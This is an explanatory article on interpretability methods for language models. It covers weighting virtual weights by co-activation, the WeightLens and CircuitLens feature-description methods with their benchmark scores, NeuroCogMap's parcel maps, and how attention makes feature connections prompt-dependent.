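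Suppose four out of ten tokens are French words, four are Arabic letters and two are neither. The connection from the French feature to the later feature has an ERA of $0.4\cdot 3\cdot 1 = 1.2$ and a TWERA of $(0.4\cdot 3)/0.4\cdot 1 = 3$. Both are zero for the connection from the Arabic feature.

The correction also helped in a research model with 18 layers. Many of the strongest virtual weights of a feature that promotes the names of games connected it to features with no obvious relation to games. After sorting by TWERA, many more of the top connections made sense, and sensible ones that had already ranked high, such as the connection to a feature for ultimate frisbee, stayed near the top. In a larger check of 1,000 features over about 150 million tokens, a substantial share of even the strongest 0.0001% of positive connections joined features that were never active together. This is only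 suggestive evidence of interference, because some of these pairs may be active together in text outside the sample.

The weighting can miss inhibitory connections. Suppose a feature for Spanish words writes $(-4, 0)$ in the small example. Whenever this feature is active, it holds the later feature at zero, which may be the connection's function. But the two are then never active together, so ERA and TWERA both score the connection as zero. A tiny virtual weight can also get a misleadingly high score merely because its two features often occur together. Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025) object in *Circuit Insights* that TWERA often differs greatly from the original weights and depends on the choice of texts.

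This dependence is unavoidable because the correction adds information from an activation log to the weights. Restricting the analysis to a narrow subject also uses this kind of information. For sums of two numbers below 100, the Anthropic researchers kept only features that were active on at least 10 of the 10,000 possible sums. Most of the remaining connections were easy to understand. For example, features for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 feed features for results that end in 5.

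### Describing a feature without a dataset

WeightLens, one of two methods in the paper by Golimblevskaia and colleagues, uses no collection of texts at all. It describes a transcoder feature by the tokens that activate it, working from the first layer to the last:

1. Multiply the feature's reading direction by the embedding of every vocabulary token. Keep the tokens whose result is at least 4 standard deviations above the average in GPT-2 small, or 4.5 in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B.
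2. Compute the virtual weights from all features in earlier layers. Keep those at least 3 standard deviations above the average, and add the tokens from their descriptions to the list.
3. Run each token on the list through the model by itself, and keep only the ones that activate the feature.
4. Merge different forms of the same word.

The third step is important because the first two let through many accidental connections. If virtual weights followed a bell curve, about 22 of the 16,384 features in each earlier layer would pass the limit of 3 standard deviations by chance. The method therefore uses weights to choose a few candidates and activations to test them.

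At least one token passed the test for 58.8% of features in GPT-2 small, 32.7% in Gemma and 25.4% in Llama. For about 250 features in each of ten Gemma layers, Golimblevskaia and colleagues compared these descriptions with two sets that language models wrote from texts on which each feature was active. One set came from the public website Neuronpedia, and the researchers produced the other from strongly activating texts. A language model helped score all descriptions on four questions, with 1 as the best score. The table shows averages over the ten layers.

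| Question | WeightLens | From activating texts | Neuronpedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do new texts written from the description activate the feature? | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Is the feature more active on matching texts than on others? | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| Is it active only on matching texts? | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Does changing the feature change the output as described? | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

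WeightLens does best on the first question because it lists exact tokens, whereas the other descriptions tend to be too general. It does worse on the third because many features also respond to contexts that a single token can't show. The near-zero scores in the last row mean that all three methods reveal little about what a feature does to the output. Golimblevskaia and colleagues attribute this partly to redundancy, since changing one transcoder feature rarely has a large effect.

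The equal or better scores therefore apply to features that respond to particular tokens. WeightLens didn't identify most features in the two newer models as this kind, and it found the fewest in the middle layers. Golimblevskaia and colleagues suggest that rotary position encoding is the reason, since GPT-2 doesn't use it and shows no such drop. But the models differ in many other ways, so this is a guess.

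Gemma's feature 8,684 in layer 20 shows why the vocabulary alone isn't enough. The feature is active on the word "all" and its variants, but the tokens with the strongest direct connections to it are "Penh", "Gaulle" and "Permanente", which are unrelated to "all" and don't activate the feature. WeightLens still identifies the feature correctly in its second step, because the feature has an extremely strong connection from a layer 18 feature whose top tokens are "All", "all" and "ALL".

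When the researchers traced the prompt "The team completed all", the embedding of "all" contributed slightly more to the layer-20 feature than the layer-18 feature did. The direct product of the embedding and the reading direction had not shown this. The traced contribution also includes what attention heads pass along, which may explain the difference.

The test on single tokens can also discard a correct connection. One feature in layer 3 responds to Python code that draws plots with the library matplotlib. A feature for "plots" and "plotted" connects strongly to it, but neither word alone activates the matplotlib feature, so WeightLens drops both. The only token left is "receptor", which does activate the feature but doesn't help identify the code it responds to.

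### Adding the path through attention

The second method, CircuitLens, is meant for features that depend on context. It takes 100 texts on which a feature is active, from barely to strongly, and computes how much each earlier token $s$ contributed to feature $j$ at token $t$ through each attention head:

$$a_{ts}\;\, e_j\cdot(W_O W_V\, x_s)$$

Here $a_{ts}$ is the head's attention share and $x_s$ is the stream at the earlier token. CircuitLens hides tokens that contributed little and groups the texts by which heads and earlier features were involved. A language model then describes each group.

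A feature's inputs and effects can reveal a pattern that its activations alone obscure. One feature in layer 12 of Gemma was active on a seemingly random mix of words. The tokens that contributed to it through attention were earlier mentions of the same thing, or words such as "the", "this" and "former", so the feature seems to mark things that the text has already introduced. Another feature, in layer 21, is active on "on" and some verbs, but its main effect is to make the model continue with phrases like "the basis of".

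CircuitLens still needs data, because knowing the path helps to explain why a feature was active in a text, but one still has to find the texts. With 24 million tokens of text, its descriptions scored 0.43 on the first question in the table, the same as descriptions that the researchers made from strongly activating texts among 2.3 billion tokens. On the third question, its descriptions scored 0.45 and the others 0.62. With the larger collection, CircuitLens scored 0.62 on the first question, clearly above the other descriptions, and 0.64 on the third, barely above them. (These averages cover a different selection of features from the table's.)

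### Structural and functional maps

Neuroscientists distinguish a structural map of the brain, which shows the physical connections between regions, from a functional map, which shows which regions' activity rises and falls together. Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026) draw both kinds of map for language models in *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models*. Their units are groups of sparse-autoencoder features, which they call parcels, after the neuroscience term for divisions of the cortex.

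They first ran Gemma 2 2B and two other models on questions and answers from many benchmarks and averaged each feature's activation over each sentence of the answer. For Gemma 2 2B, they dropped features that were active in fewer than 3% of sentences. They also dropped the less selective half of the rest, using the index

$$G = 1 - \frac{\big(\text{mean of } |x|\big)^2}{\text{mean of } x^2}$$

where $x$ is the feature's activation in each sentence. A feature that is equally active everywhere has $G=0$, and one that is active at a constant strength in 5% of sentences has $G=0.95$. Each remaining feature $j$, from layer $\ell_j$, then joined the parcel $p$ with the lowest cost

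$$J(j,p) = 1-\cos(v_j,\mu_p) + 0.01\sum_{\ell} r_{p,\ell}\,|\ell-\ell_j|$$

Here $v_j$ is a compressed version of the feature's activity across sentences, $\mu_p$ is the average for the parcel, and $r_{p,\ell}$ is the share of the parcel's features that are in layer $\ell$. The second term mildly favours features from nearby layers. A distance of ten layers has the same effect as a drop of 0.1 in cosine similarity.

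Dividing the model into 270 parcels gave the best combined score for clear separation, good descriptions and little overlap, among the numbers tested from 10 to 300. A language model rated the descriptions and the overlap, so 270 is more a convenient level of detail than a discovery about the model being studied.

The structural map consists of estimated directed connections between parcels across layers. The functional map measures how strongly the activity of two parcels is coupled over the tokens of an answer. Sun and colleagues warn that coupling alone doesn't show that one parcel influences another, since both might respond to the same input. They interpret coupling together with the structural map.

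The coupling between parcels changed with the model's behaviour even though the weights stayed the same. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, a parcel for checking truth was more strongly coupled to one for detecting affirmation when the model answered correctly. When it answered wrongly, two parcels for geography and countries were more strongly coupled. A structural map is the same in both cases, so it can't show whether the model will answer correctly.

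These differences are weak evidence, with p-values of 0.0087 and 0.026. The 270 parcels form 36,315 possible pairs, and about 940 of them would reach 0.026 by chance, though fewer would if one tests only structurally connected pairs. The difference between successful and failed refusals of harmful requests is much clearer, with a p-value below $10^{-300}$ for one pair. On one benchmark, changing the activity of selected parcels also raised Gemma 2 2B's refusal rate for harmful requests from 38.3% to 98.6%. This shows that the parcels affect refusal, but it doesn't test the individual connections between them.

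Averaging over groups also hides connections. Suppose parcels P and Q have two features each, with the following virtual weights:

| | Q1 | Q2 |
|---|---|---|
| **P1** | 1 | −1 |
| **P2** | −1 | 1 |

Suppose one parcel contains features P1 and P2, and another contains Q1 and Q2. P1 strongly activates Q1 and suppresses Q2, and P2 does the reverse. The weights between the parcels average to zero, so a map of average weights shows no connection. Averaging activations over a sentence also loses information. Two features can end up in one parcel because they are active in the same sentences, even if they are never active at the same token, where a direct connection between them would matter. Rare features may not appear on the map at all.

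### Connections that depend on the prompt

A direct virtual weight stays the same from one text to the next, but a connection through an attention head also depends on the attention share, which the model computes afresh for every prompt. Suppose feature $i$ is active at an earlier token whose score before the softmax is 2, and the only other token has a score of 0. The earlier token then gets $e^2/(e^2+e^0)$, or 88%, of the head's attention. Adding a third token with a score of 4 reduces this share to 12%. The weights, the activation of feature $i$ and the earlier token's score haven't changed, but the connection is now less than a seventh as strong.

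The scores also have a source in the weights, but it involves pairs of features. If the streams at the two tokens are sums of feature directions, with activations $z_a$ at the current token and $z'_b$ at the earlier one, the score is

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{d_h}}\sum_{a,b} z_a\, z'_b\,(W_Q d_a)\cdot(W_K d_b)$$

The product of the two vectors in brackets is fixed (for each distance between the tokens, if the model uses rotary position encoding). With 16,384 features, each head has 268 million pairs of features, most of which never occur in practice. If 64 features are active at each token, 4,096 pairs contribute to one score, so the sum becomes manageable only once the prompt is known.

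Tracing methods that hold the attention shares fixed miss this part of the computation. For example, when a text mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after "Aunt", the model predicts "Sally" because a head attends to the token that followed "Aunt" the first time. These methods show only that the earlier "Sally" contributed to the prediction, not why the head attended to it. In a multiple-choice question, the same limitation can hide how the model recognised the correct option.

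*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) addresses this gap by explaining attention patterns through pairs of features and adding the result to the graph for a prompt. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Tassis and colleagues, 2026) also traces why each head attends where it does. Both methods combine fixed weights with the activations from one prompt, so their results describe the connections used on that prompt and may not apply to other prompts.
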